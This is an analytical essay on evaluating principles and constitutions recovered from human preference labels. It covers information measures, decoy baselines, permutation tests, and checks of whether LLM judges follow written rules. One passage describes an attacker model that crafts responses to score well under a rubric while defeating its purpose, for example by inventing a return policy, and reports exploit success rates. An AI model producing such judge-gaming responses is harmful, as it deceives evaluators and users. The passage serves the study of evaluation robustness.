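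Measuring information in bits also handles the reversed labels correctly without a special baseline. A judge that is right 26.9% of the time provides 0.16 bits per pair, the same as one that is right 73.1% of the time. The 66.4% accuracy with the constitutions corresponds to 0.08 bits per pair. By this measure, adding a constitution to GPT-4o halved the information in its verdicts.

Real judges are more confident about some pairs than others, and accuracy doesn't reflect this. Suppose one judge is 65% sure of every verdict, and another is 80% sure on half the pairs and 50% sure on the rest. Both are calibrated and right 65% of the time, but the second provides 0.139 bits per pair, more than twice as much as the first. A constitution could produce that improvement without raising accuracy. Detecting it requires the judge's probabilities, which are scored by log loss, the average of $-\log_2$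 of the probability the judge gave to the actual label.

### Usable information and value profiles

The general version of this idea is usable information, which Xu and colleagues (2020) define in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary information theory ignores the effort of extracting information. An encrypted file of the raters' choices contains everything about them, but a judge without the key learns nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that someone could actually use, and ask how well the best of them does:

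$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

$Y$ is the label, $X$ is the predictor's input, and $f[X](Y)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the label. The usable information in $X$ is the drop in log loss when the predictor receives $X$. In our comparison, the judge receives the pair of responses in both conditions, so the usable information in the principles is the further drop in log loss when the judge also receives them.

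In ordinary information theory, a summary cannot contain more information about the labels than the examples it came from. But processing can increase usable information by making it easier to extract. A judge might learn little from a hundred raw preference pairs but do well with five sentences that summarise them. It therefore makes sense to measure the usable information in a written summary as a percentage of that in the examples, which could in principle exceed 100%.

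Sorensen and colleagues (2025) make this comparison for individual people in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. A language model reads one person's ratings of some items and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that seem to lie behind the ratings. A second model, the decoder, then estimates that person's ratings of other items. The researchers measure how much the profile improves the decoder's predictions, and compare this with the improvement from the person's demographic details or from the original ratings.

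In a hypothetical case, the decoder's log loss might be 1.00 bits per rating with no information about the rater, 0.80 with the rater's examples, and 0.85 with only the profile. The examples then reduce the loss by 0.20 bits and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information.

Sorensen and colleagues found that profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the examples. The examples were the most informative, followed by the profiles and then demographics. Grouping raters by similar profiles explained more of the variation between them than the most predictive demographic grouping did.

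This result is more favourable than any of the gains for constitutions on ordinary preference data, and the baseline helps explain why. Without any information about the rater, the decoder can already predict what people in general would say, so a profile that says only that the person values honesty and kindness won't improve its predictions. A profile helps only if it describes what sets the rater apart, and there is much more of that to capture in a profile of one person than in a constitution written for thousands.

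However, the percentage doesn't measure how much a rater's examples improved predictions in the first place. If they improved predictions by only 0.01 bits, a profile that kept 70% of that improvement would still be almost useless for predicting the rater's choices.

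## Random, generic and borrowed principles as comparisons

A constitution can improve a judge merely by making it read the responses more carefully. The no-principles baseline can't separate this effect from that of the principles' content, because it removes the whole list. Decoy principles replace the recovered ones and have the same form and length, but come from a source other than the data in question. What the comparison can show depends on that source.

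| Decoy | What stays the same | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random: drawn from a pool written for other data | The instructions, and the number and length of the principles | The contents of the constitution matter |
| Generic: broad enough to suit any data | The list, and ordinary good sense about answers | The constitution holds more than what nearly everyone wants |
| Borrowed: recovered from other people by the same method | The list, the method, the number of labels, and any taste that people share | The constitution describes these people in particular |

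Suppose a judge given a constitution recovered from one person's choices matches 68% of 400 further choices by the same person. The judge matches 63% with no constitution, 57% with random principles, 66% with generic ones, and an average of 66.5% with other people's constitutions. A researcher who compared the recovered constitution only with random principles could report an 11-point advantage. But its advantage over other people's constitutions is only 1.5 points on average, or six choices out of 400. Any single decoy constitution may happen to be unusually good or bad, so it is better to draw many and see where the recovered one ranks among them.

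### Principles drawn at random

Random principles are the easiest comparison to beat, and a badly made set is easier to beat than giving the judge no principles. The unrelated constitution in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, with its rules about cats and dogs, matched 47% of the UltraFeedback labels, about 24 points less than the constitution recovered by the original method. This gap is not strong evidence for the recovered principles, because judges given no principles in *PReMISE* matched more than 80% of the labels from the same dataset. The comparison is rough, since the judges and the selection of pairs differ. The most likely explanation for the 47% is that the rules about pets never applied, so the judge guessed.

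A fair random decoy therefore has to match the recovered principles in coverage as well as length. If a decoy applies to a tenth of the pairs and the judge tosses a coin on the rest, its expected accuracy is at most

$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 55\%,$$

even if the decoy is right every time it applies. The invented conciseness rule, which is right on only 60% of the pairs it covers, would reach 58% because it covers 80 in 100. To match coverage, a researcher could take candidate principles recovered from other datasets, record their votes on the present pairs, and pair each recovered principle with a decoy that applies about as often. If the executor is a majority of principle votes, drawing a thousand such sets costs nothing further in model calls.

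To measure what the labels add, the random principles must also come from a pool written without access to the labels. The untested candidates that Findeis and colleagues drew at random don't meet this requirement, because the discoverer wrote them after reading the labels.

Even a well-matched random decoy can be easy to beat. With one of the two standard prompts, the discoverer proposes rules that select bad traits, so a pool made this way contains many rules for picking the worse response. Any list that favors better answers will beat a random draw from that pool, even if its author never saw the raters' choices.

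### Principles that would suit anyone

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published a classroom demonstration of how readily people accept a description that would fit almost anyone. He gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book, but told each student it was based on their answers. The students rated how well the sketch captured their personality on a scale from 0 to 5, and the ratings averaged about 4.3. One line read "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Another described the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others.

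Most of the statements probably were true of Forer's students, but they were wrong to treat that fit as evidence that the test worked. To check whether it did, they would have needed to compare their sketches with each other's, which would have shown that the sketches were identical.

Recovered principles can also be generic, even when a researcher tries to prevent it. For the Chatbot Arena users, Findeis and colleagues changed the discoverer's prompt to require rules specific to the samples and their topic, in the form "select x over y if z", and to forbid generic ones. One of the resulting constitutions still opens with the rule about a clear and accurate explanation.

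The tendency appears at scale in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* by Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), who gave GPT-4o 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and asked what preferences could explain each one. The explanations fell under clarity for 48% of the choices, thoroughness for 39% and accuracy for 29% (most choices received two explanations). Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset, which contains many technical questions and many weak models whose answers really were unclear or wrong. That seems right but incomplete, because "clarity" can also be used to praise almost any winning response, and GPT-4o might have used it nearly as often if told that the other response had won.

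A generic decoy can be made in a minute by asking a language model for five principles of a good answer without showing it any data. The PopAlign baseline is similar, because the judge writes its own principles without access to human labels. Findeis and colleagues quote a typical one: "A good response should be accurate, relevant, and provide clear and practical information." The judge's own principles did as well as the recovered ones on the original AlpacaEval labels, but much worse on labels that nobody could guess from common sense. On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o matched 30.2% with its own principles and 66.4% with recovered ones. On the planted rules about cats, colours and ice cream, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 38.9% with its own principles and 86.7% with recovered ones.

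So far, recovered constitutions have beaten generic principles only when the raters wanted something unusual. The comparison is a little unfair to the recovered constitutions, because PopAlign writes new principles for every pair after seeing the responses. A fixed list of generic principles would be a fairer baseline.

### A measure of specificity that needs no labels

*PReMISE* approaches generic principles from another direction. It asks whether a set of criteria applies more often to the prompts it came from than to prompts from elsewhere. If $n_i$ of a rubric's $k$ criteria apply to the $i$-th of $N$ prompts, its applicability to those prompts is

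$$\text{applicability} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}{kN},$$

the average share of the criteria that apply to a prompt. Specificity is applicability on the source prompts minus applicability on the outside prompts. A criterion about citing case law would score high if it came from a dataset of legal questions, and a criterion about being helpful would score about zero wherever it came from.

The comparison of methods uses criteria derived from UltraFeedback, with HH-RLHF as the outside dataset.

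| Source of the criteria | Number of criteria | Apply to source prompts | Apply to outside prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4 | 82.4% | 88.3% | −5.9 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 4 | 63.0% | 67.6% | −4.6 |
| CritiQ | 9 | 75.3% | 74.1% | +1.2 |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 3.0% | 1.3% | +1.7 |
| AutoRule | 25 | 40.3% | 36.0% | +4.3 |
| *PReMISE*, first version | 20 | 57.7% | 50.2% | +7.5 |

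The criteria that Inverse Constitutional AI derived from 1,000 preference pairs applied 4.6 points more often to outside prompts than to the ones they came from. *PReMISE* takes this as a sign that the criteria are too generic to distinguish their own source. On this measure, Inverse Constitutional AI resembles AgentEval, the only other method with a negative gap, which derives its criteria from a task description and uses no preference data.

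But the figure is based on four criteria from one dataset. If three of them applied equally often to both sets of prompts, a difference of only about 18 points in the fourth would produce the whole gap. Subtraction also penalises narrow criteria, because a criterion that applies to 3% of prompts cannot have a gap above three points. Dividing the two rates instead changes the ranking. Auto-Rubric's criteria apply 2.3 times as often to home prompts as to outside prompts, compared with 1.15 times for the first version of *PReMISE*.

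A larger limitation is that the measure depends only on the prompts, not on what people preferred. If one group's constitution favoured concise answers and another's favoured detailed ones, both would apply to nearly every prompt anywhere, so both would have a specificity of zero despite the groups' opposite tastes. Conversely, a rule that code should run without errors would apply more often to programmers' prompts, yet hardly anyone would disagree with it. The largest gap in the paper, 30 points, is for criteria that the final version of *PReMISE* derived from expert prompts on Chatbot Arena, which apply to 58% of those prompts and 28% of UltraFeedback's. Criteria from HelpSteer3 have a gap of only three points. The 30-point gap suggests that experts ask about different things, but the measure cannot show whether they also want different things.

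For the question of whose preferences a constitution describes, the labels have to come back in.

### Principles recovered from other people

A constitution recovered from someone else has been through the same discoverer, clustering and filter as the one under test. It will also contain many of the tastes most people share. If both constitutions include a principle favoring accurate answers, that principle can't give either an advantage.

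Findeis and colleagues tried this with two Chatbot Arena users and with two groups of PRISM participants. They recovered a constitution of up to three principles from each user's labels and had GPT-4o apply both constitutions to both users' pairs, then did the same for the groups. The percentages are averages over six seeds.

| Whose labels | Pairs | No constitution | Their own constitution | The other's constitution |
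|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena user A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| Chatbot Arena user B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| PRISM group A (Mistral-7b wins) | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| PRISM group B (Llama-2-7b loses) | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

In every row the judge does best with the constitution that came from the same people. Findeis and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that their constitutions "successfully capture individual differences". The evidence for that is thin, because each user's own constitution matched just over one more label than the borrowed one did.

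The gap between own and borrowed constitutions would probably have appeared even if the two users had identical tastes. There was no held-out split, so the judge applied each user's own constitution to the pairs it was derived from, and the borrowed constitution to new pairs. With nine labels and a hundred candidates, some worthless principle will almost certainly fit eight of the labels by luck, and that fit won't carry over to another user's labels. A fair comparison would score both constitutions on pairs that neither was derived from, but 12 and nine labels are too few for that.

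Findeis and colleagues also chose the two users because their preferences differed, and they say the result will vary for other pairs and will be strongest for people with opposite tastes. The choice creates a further problem if it relied on the labels themselves, because among thousands of people with a dozen labels each, some will look very different from one another by chance, and a search for contrasting users will find them.

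The demand for topic-specific rules may also have contributed. A borrowed constitution can fail because its rules don't apply to the other person's questions, even if the two people have similar tastes. For example, a rule for choosing between two translations won't help with a question about tax.

The PRISM gaps are much larger, at 27 points for group A and 24 for group B. But each gap combines how much a group's own constitution helps with how much the borrowed one hurts. For group B, its own constitution raised the judge's accuracy by 4.4 points, while group A's constitution lowered it by 19. Most of the apparent specificity therefore comes from the harm done by an unsuitable borrowed constitution. A constitution from someone with ordinary tastes would have been a better comparison than one from a group selected for being unusual in a different way.

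With group A's constitution, the judge's verdicts match 37.9% of group B's labels. Reversing every verdict would therefore match 62.1%, slightly more than the judge achieves with group B's own constitution. Group A's principles favour conciseness, while group B's are more varied but often favour more detailed descriptions, so a single contrast between short and long answers may account for much of the result in both groups.

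Group A's conciseness may still reflect Mistral-7b's style rather than the participants' taste. Running the procedure with six seeds doesn't help decide which, because every run uses the same 30 pairs. The narrow range of results (73% to 83% for group A's own constitution) measures randomness in the algorithm, not how results would vary with other participants.

Data from PRISM could settle the question. Its participants compared 21 models, so many people outside group A must have preferred Mistral-7b to another model at some point. One could recover a constitution from 30 such pairs and apply it to group A's pairs. If it did as well as group A's own constitution, both would be descriptions of Mistral-7b. If it did clearly worse on unseen pairs, that would be some evidence that group A likes Mistral-7b for reasons particular to the group.

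Findeis and colleagues report another exchange of constitutions, this time tested on unseen pairs. They drew 100 pairs from each of two parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. In one part, raters had chosen the more helpful response. In the other, people had written prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and raters had chosen the less harmful response. GPT-4o-mini recovered constitutions from each set and applied them to 1,000 new pairs of each kind, with three seeds. Each kind of constitution beat the unaided judge on its own kind of data but transferred poorly to the other kind. All the harmlessness constitutions contained rules against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness constitutions often had rules about tone and engaging the user.

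Overfitting can't explain this result, which makes it better evidence than either of the smaller experiments. But it shows only that the method can tell two sets of instructions apart. The two kinds of raters had different tasks and saw very different prompts. Differences between people doing the same task are likely to be much subtler.

### How many people a borrowed comparison needs

With more than two people, every constitution can serve as a decoy for everybody else. Let $a_{ij}$ be the judge's accuracy on person $i$'s unseen labels when it uses person $j$'s constitution. For $K$ people, the average advantage of a person's own constitution is

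$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(a_{ii} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}\right).$$

Each bracket compares constitutions on the same person's labels, so it doesn't matter that some people are easier to predict than others.

A permutation test checks whether $S$ could be due to chance by reassigning the constitutions to people in every possible way and recomputing $S$ each time. If the constitutions contain nothing personal, the true assignment is as likely as any other to give the highest $S$. With $K$ people, there are $K!$ assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/K!$. For two users or two groups this is 1/2, so no result can reach the 5% level. For four people it is 1/24, or about 4%, and for five it is 1/120.

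Those minimums assume that the true assignment beats all the others, which requires a strong effect, so a real study should include dozens of people. Each person should label enough pairs to recover a constitution and test it on separate pairs. PRISM has about five pairs per person, which is too few for individuals but enough for groups of a few hundred people. The participants should be sampled at random, or at least chosen without looking at their preferences.

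### Reasons shown to people

People, as well as language models, can judge a recovered principle. People can say whether it sounds like the reason for a choice, but given Forer's findings, one should hesitate to trust their answers without a decoy principle for comparison.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did provide decoys. They recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 tasks. A task showed a question from Chatbot Arena, the two responses, and which one an earlier rater had preferred, and asked why that response had won. Participants could tick any number of six options. Applied to the basil pair, with invented reasons, the options might look like this:

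| Where the reason comes from | Example |
|---|---|
| This pair | Brief watering advice |
| Another pair with the same topic and kind of preference | Short answer about compost |
| Any pair with the same topic | Lists the tools for pruning |
| Any pair with the same kind of preference | One-line function |
| Any pair at all | Lively opening to the story |
| None of these | Other reason(s) |

The results are reported as ratios. The first is $R_1/R_5$, where $R_1$ is the rate at which people tick the reason written for the pair and $R_5$ is the rate for a reason taken from any pair. It would be 1 if people couldn't tell the two apart. The second compares the pair's own reason with one from the same topic. The other two replace the pair's own reason with another from the same category, such as conciseness. One of these ignores the topic and the other holds it constant. All four ratios were significantly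 above 1 for the human participants and for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.7. People ticked the pair's own reason more than 70% of the time, and the models more than 90%.

These results show that GPT-4o wrote reasons that fit, but not that the reasons explain the choice. A control reason taken from another conversation can fail simply because it doesn't describe the text. Anyone can see that a lively opening to the story is irrelevant to a basil plant without knowing anything about preferences. Matching the topic helps only partly, since a reason about pruning tools is also false of both basil responses. The comparisons between categories have the same problem. A reason from the conciseness category is true of a short answer more often than a random reason is, so participants may tick it because the preferred response is visibly short.

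A stricter decoy is a reason written for the same pair with the label reversed. If GPT-4o were told that the rater preferred the nine numbered steps, it would write something about thorough guidance, which fits the basil conversation as well as the reason about brevity does. The test should show half the participants the real label with its reason, and the other half the reversed label with its reason. Showing both reasons to a participant who knows that the short response won would make the test too easy, because only one of them describes that response. If people accept 70% of the real reasons and 68% of the reversed ones, their acceptance measures how well GPT-4o can defend either side. A large difference would be more encouraging, though some of it would arise because good reasons are easier to find for a plainly better response.

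Vodrahalli and colleagues also conclude that their categories cover over 90% of real human preferences, because people ticked the last option, "other reason(s)", only 8.35% of the time. But the participants were explaining strangers' choices, with a plausible reason tailored to each pair already on the screen, so the low rate shows only that they found something to tick. The reversed-label condition would help interpret this figure too, since people might tick "other" just as rarely there.

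### What the 89% counts

In the same study, GPT-4o's explanations of the 18,319 choices contained 4,469 different phrases, such as "Simplicity of Language" or "Effective Hook". GPT-4o sorted the phrases into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that each appeared in at least 1% of the data. Those 21 categories hold more than 89% of the phrases. The study is best known for the stronger claim in its abstract that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals.

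The 89% is a share of distinct phrases, not of choices. The calculation also doesn't track which person made which choice, as a claim about variation across individuals would require. Counting each phrase once also gives odd weights to the categories. Conciseness helps explain 15% of the choices but has only 28 phrases, presumably because there are few ways to say that something is short. Engagement helps explain 11% but has 237 phrases, so it counts more than eight times as much as conciseness in the 89% figure.

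The 89% figure also lacks a null baseline. If GPT-4o had explained choices with randomised labels, it would still have written about clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, and 21 categories might well have covered about as many of its phrases. Until someone runs this test, the figure is better evidence about GPT-4o's vocabulary than about people's preferences.

### Choosing between whole constitutions

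Bell and colleagues surveyed people to compare a constitution from their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. Their method uses a language model to rephrase HelpSteer2 raters' written reasons as principles. It clusters these, summarises the five most central in each cluster, and keeps the summaries that best predict the relevant preferences. It then adds principles drawn from PRISM participants' own descriptions of how AI systems should behave in general. People preferred the Grounded Constitutional AI constitution, both for themselves and for widespread use, and considered it more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded morally.

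This is direct and useful evidence about which constitution people would rather live under, but much weaker evidence about which one better explains a set of choices. For example, few people would object to the principle that AI should not give vile or unethical responses, which is one of the general principles in the paper's examples. But Bell and colleagues point out that such values rarely appear in the preference data, because the models that produced the responses had already learned to avoid such behaviour. People can therefore approve of a principle that applies to hardly any of the pairs.

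The standards for judging a constitution may even favour platitudes. Bell and colleagues take some of theirs from legal and political philosophy, including generality and consensus, the latter based on John Rawls's idea that a constitution should be acceptable to everyone it governs. Both are sensible requirements for rules that will apply to millions of people, but a good generic decoy also meets them. Principles that everyone accepts can't reveal much about how one group of raters differs from another.

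Rephrasing can also make principles more generic. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user wanted a topic explained in depth, and a rater preferred one response because it set out how it would explain the topic. The language model turned the rater's reasons into two principles, one of which was to "use structured and specific information to improve clarity and reduce confusion". Anyone could have written that principle, even though it came from a particular rater's genuine reason.

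It's also impossible to tell from a vote between two lists which principles decided it. A few reassuring safety rules could win the vote for a list whose other rules people would rate no higher than the rival's. Having people rate each principle separately, without knowing its source, could separate the appeal of the individual rules from the appeal of the selection. Comparing only the principles that came from the raters' written reasons would be even fairer to Inverse Constitutional AI, which had no survey of general values to draw on.

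To test whether people recognise themselves in a constitution, one could show each rater five constitutions, their own and four recovered from other raters, and ask them to pick out their own. Forer's class was not given this kind of comparison. Raters who guessed would be right one time in five, so with 50 raters, 16 or more correct picks would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The constitutions would have to leave out topics, since people could otherwise find their own by remembering what they had asked about. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because people may not know their own preferences well enough to recognise an accurate description of them.

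## Whether the judge applies the principles as written

A judge may make little use of a constitution even when that constitution beats every decoy. In Clifford and colleagues' run with AlpacaEval and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, a judge with 30 recovered principles matched 68.0% of the labels on 128 unseen pairs. More than half of the principles applied to none of these pairs, and on average only about two applied to each pair. The majority vote of the principles matched 61.7% of the labels. The judge seems to have decided many pairs on other grounds, which was possible because its instructions were to choose the response that was "better overall" based on the principles.

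Researchers can check in four ways whether the judge applies the principles as written. They can reverse a rule and see whether the verdicts reverse too, or hide the responses and see whether the verdicts are still predictable. They can also damage a response in a known way and see whether the verdict under the relevant rule changes, or give the same principles to a different executor and count the verdicts that change.

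### Reversing a rule

If a judge follows the rule "select the more concise response", changing "more" to "less" should switch its verdict on every pair where the lengths differ. If a verdict stays the same, the judge based it on something other than the rule.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) tested this on single responses. The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria written by clinicians, and took answers from two small models, Gemma and LLaMA. Mistral-7B rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then graded each answer against both versions. Its verdict flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's.

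| The judge's two verdicts | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies one version and violates the other | 168 | 322 |
| Violates both versions | 824 | 646 |
| Satisfies both versions | 8 | 31 |

In nearly all the cases where the verdict didn't flip, the judge failed the answer under both the original principle and its reversal. Faulty reversals could cause this. If "tells the patient to see a doctor today" becomes "tells the patient not to see a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors violates both versions, and the judge is right to fail it twice. Someone checking the reversals by hand could easily miss the fault, because the second version looks like the opposite of the first.

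The 16.8% flip rate mostly reflects how rarely this judge passes an answer. It passed 133 of Gemma's answers under one version of the criterion and 51 under the other. Even if no answer had passed both, only 184 (18.4%) could have flipped.

Neither explanation covers the bottom row, since no answer can satisfy both a rule and its opposite. If passing one version had no bearing on passing the other, about 7 of Gemma's answers and 29 of LLaMA's would pass both, and 8 and 31 did. So the judge scored a criterion and its opposite as if they were unrelated, which is arguably worse than the headline figures suggest. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few dozen answers, some rewrites may not have reversed the criterion, and good answers tend to pass any criterion, which raises the count.

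The judge was also weak. In a companion test, Mistral-7B wrote two responses for each of 493 criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed 59% of the responses meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it. It passed only the response meant to satisfy the criterion in 186 pairs, and only the one meant to violate it in 88. Bagaria and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, which makes answers vary between runs, so some of the flips and failures are probably noise. A much stronger judge may behave differently.

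Other evidence suggests that better judges respond to the rules they read. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. At least 99% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". Moving the exceptions to a different place in the policy, which shouldn't matter, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. But a judge can follow a lenient policy just by approving more, while a reversed rule requires it to approve what it would normally reject. GPT-3.5-Turbo did badly at this with the constitutions recovered from reversed AlpacaEval labels.

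Strong judges still depart from the written rules. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 checked whether a programmer had merged similar software tests. It passed the work after finding some merged tests, but overlooked the repetitive ones that remained. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right filter because the answer didn't call the filter a necessary safeguard, though the rule didn't require that. Both cases are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

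A judge can also misread a reversed rule while trying to follow it. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer-support dialogues, found that judges agreed less with one another when a requirement was phrased as a negation. One judge identified the relevant behaviour correctly but then applied the negated rule backwards. It is therefore better to reverse "select the more concise response" as "select the longer response" than as "do not select the more concise response".

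Preference pairs avoid some of HealthBench's problems. One of two responses is almost always shorter, so "shorter" and "longer" are true opposites, and a judge that has to choose one response can't reject both. But a few perverse rules could still change the judge's persona and reverse its verdicts even on pairs those rules don't cover, as Findeis and colleagues suspected. To detect this, one can reverse a single principle and compare the pairs it covers with the pairs it doesn't. Suppose reversing the conciseness rule flips 45% of verdicts where the rule applies and 8% elsewhere, and an unchanged rerun flips 7%. The judge is then using the rule on many of the pairs it covers. If the reversal flipped 45% of verdicts everywhere, the rule's wording would explain very little of the change.

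### Hiding the response

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the answer. The largest dataset had about 43,000 criteria. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on satisfied criteria with the accuracy on violated ones, so any constant guess scores 50%. Raw accuracy would be a poor measure because always guessing the more common verdict was right for 78% to 89% of the criteria in the main HealthBench set, depending on which model wrote the answers.

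The verdicts could be predictable because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, not because the judge hardly reads the answers. Far more answers will "use plain language" than "give the correct starting dose for a child under five", so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be predictable. Longer criteria were violated more often in this data, as we would expect if they demand more. Bagaria and colleagues recognise that difficulty could explain the correlation, and ran the reversal tests to separate the two explanations.

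A direct baseline would train the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts about the same answers. If the text of a criterion predicts the clinicians' verdicts just as well, the correlation reflects difficulty. If it predicts the judge's verdicts much better, the judge is probably reacting to the wording.

When a judge applies a constitution to preference pairs, hiding part of each response is a more useful test than hiding both responses completely. For example, one could show the judge the constitution and only the word counts of the two responses. If it matched 65% of the labels this way and 66% with the full text, principles about accuracy or tone could hardly be contributing, however sensible they sounded. Hiding everything is uninformative because the principles are the same for every pair, so accuracy has to be about 50% when the order of the responses is shuffled.

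### Damaging the response

AgentEval, the system whose criteria *PReMISE* used in its comparisons, includes a deletion test that checks criteria without human labels. Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications*, had GPT-4 propose criteria for solutions to mathematics problems and score solutions from three problem-solving systems. They then deleted a random 25% of the sentences from each solution and had GPT-4 score the damaged copies. AgentEval drops a criterion if the damaged copies score at least as high as the originals on average. It also drops criteria whose scores vary too much when GPT-4 scores the same solution repeatedly.

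Scores for clarity and completeness fell after the deletions, as they should. The test also identifies criteria that aren't about the solution. The mathematics list, for example, includes the difficulty of the problem, which deleting sentences from the solution can't change.

The test works only if damaging a solution always lowers its score on a valid criterion. But removing a quarter of a solution's sentences makes it more concise, and efficiency, one of AgentEval's own criteria, is partly defined as conciseness. If raters prefer short answers, the rule "select the more concise response" could fail this test because the judge applied it correctly. A criterion that only rewarded length would pass. Arabzadeh and colleagues caution that a dropped criterion isn't necessarily bad, since GPT-4 may be unable to score it reliably. They used only GPT-4 and didn't check the results against human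 evaluations.

To test a recovered principle, we should edit the feature that the principle describes. In the basil pair, one response is two sentences long and the other is nine numbered steps. If we pad the short response until it is the longer of the two, the vote on conciseness should switch to the other response, but the vote on avoiding numbered lists should not change. If we instead rewrite the nine steps as ordinary paragraphs, only the vote on lists should change. A judge that forms one overall impression and reports it under every principle would tend to change both votes together.

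Random deletion is also a mild kind of damage. *PReMISE* uses an attacker, a language model that reads a criterion and writes a response designed to score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. For example, a fluent customer-service reply that invents a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30 days may score well under a vague rule about being helpful, factual and clear. A separate model, which isn't shown the score or the attacker's strategy, checks whether the response really is an exploit. Against the *PReMISE* criteria, 46.4% of attempts succeeded, and rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0%. Among the other sources of criteria, Auto-Rubric had the lowest rate, at 30%. The rates would presumably be much lower for ordinary responses, which aren't written to deceive.

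### Giving the same principles to another executor

A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Suppose a constitution has three, and that each has a known accuracy on the training pairs:

| Principle: select the response that… | Training accuracy | Vote on the basil pair |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | 60% | First |
| gives step-by-step guidance | 57% | Second |
| is more encouraging | 55% | Second |

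A majority rule picks the second response, by two votes to one. A priority rule follows the most accurate principle that applies, so it picks the first. The rater preferred the first, but that doesn't make priority the better rule in general. If all three principles apply to every pair and err independently, the majority rule is right 60.9% of the time and the priority rule 60%. Yet the two rules disagree on 24% of pairs, which comparing their accuracy alone would not reveal.

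Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters. They recovered principles from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with each of six language models, for 18 combinations of dataset and model. For each combination, they gave the same 30 principles to five executors: the judge, the majority rule, the priority rule, a decision tree (which applies a series of tests to the votes) and LightGBM (which adds up the outputs of many small trees). They repeated the comparison with principles from ICAI+, their refined version of Inverse Constitutional AI. The table gives averages on unseen pairs.

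| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagree on 26.6% of pairs. One of them must be right each time, and the accuracies imply that the judge is right on 15.2% of all pairs and the majority on the other 11.4%. The judge is therefore right in 57% of the disagreements, but with the refined principles this falls to 52%. The judge evidently does more than count votes, but it isn't much better than the majority vote at predicting people's choices.

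The judge also overfit less. Between training and unseen pairs, the majority vote lost almost nine points, priority voting lost five (from 65.2% to 60.1%), and the judge lost two (from 66.4% to 64.5%). If the judge had relied heavily on the 30 principles, it would probably have lost more.

The decision tree does worst partly because of its form. A tree needs at least $2^{14}$, or 16,384, endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over 29 principles exactly, but only 59 to reproduce a priority list. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to behave like a priority list, and with the refined principles the two agreed on 95.5% of pairs. This agreement reflects the form of the tree more than the raters' behavior, so reading the tree as a description of how people rank their values would be misleading.

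ICAI+ changes how the discoverer's candidates become principles. It tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled training pairs and discards those that rarely apply or are wrong too often (usually an accuracy below 55%). If a candidate's accuracy is only slightly higher, typically below 65%, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. Many of the resulting principles contain exceptions, such as one that selects the response with "the most correct and complete essential information" unless too much detail obscures accuracy.

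Clifford and colleagues interpret the higher agreement as a sign that better principles leave less for the judge to fill in. That may be right, but the model's own preferences may instead be affecting the votes rather than the final verdict. The refined principles are much broader, covering about 50% of unseen pairs on average over the 18 combinations, compared with 17% for the original ones. Deciding which response is more correct and complete is close to deciding which is better, and the voting prompt tells the model to choose the better overall fit when uncertain. A majority vote is easy to inspect, but the thirty judgments that go into it are no more transparent than the judge's.

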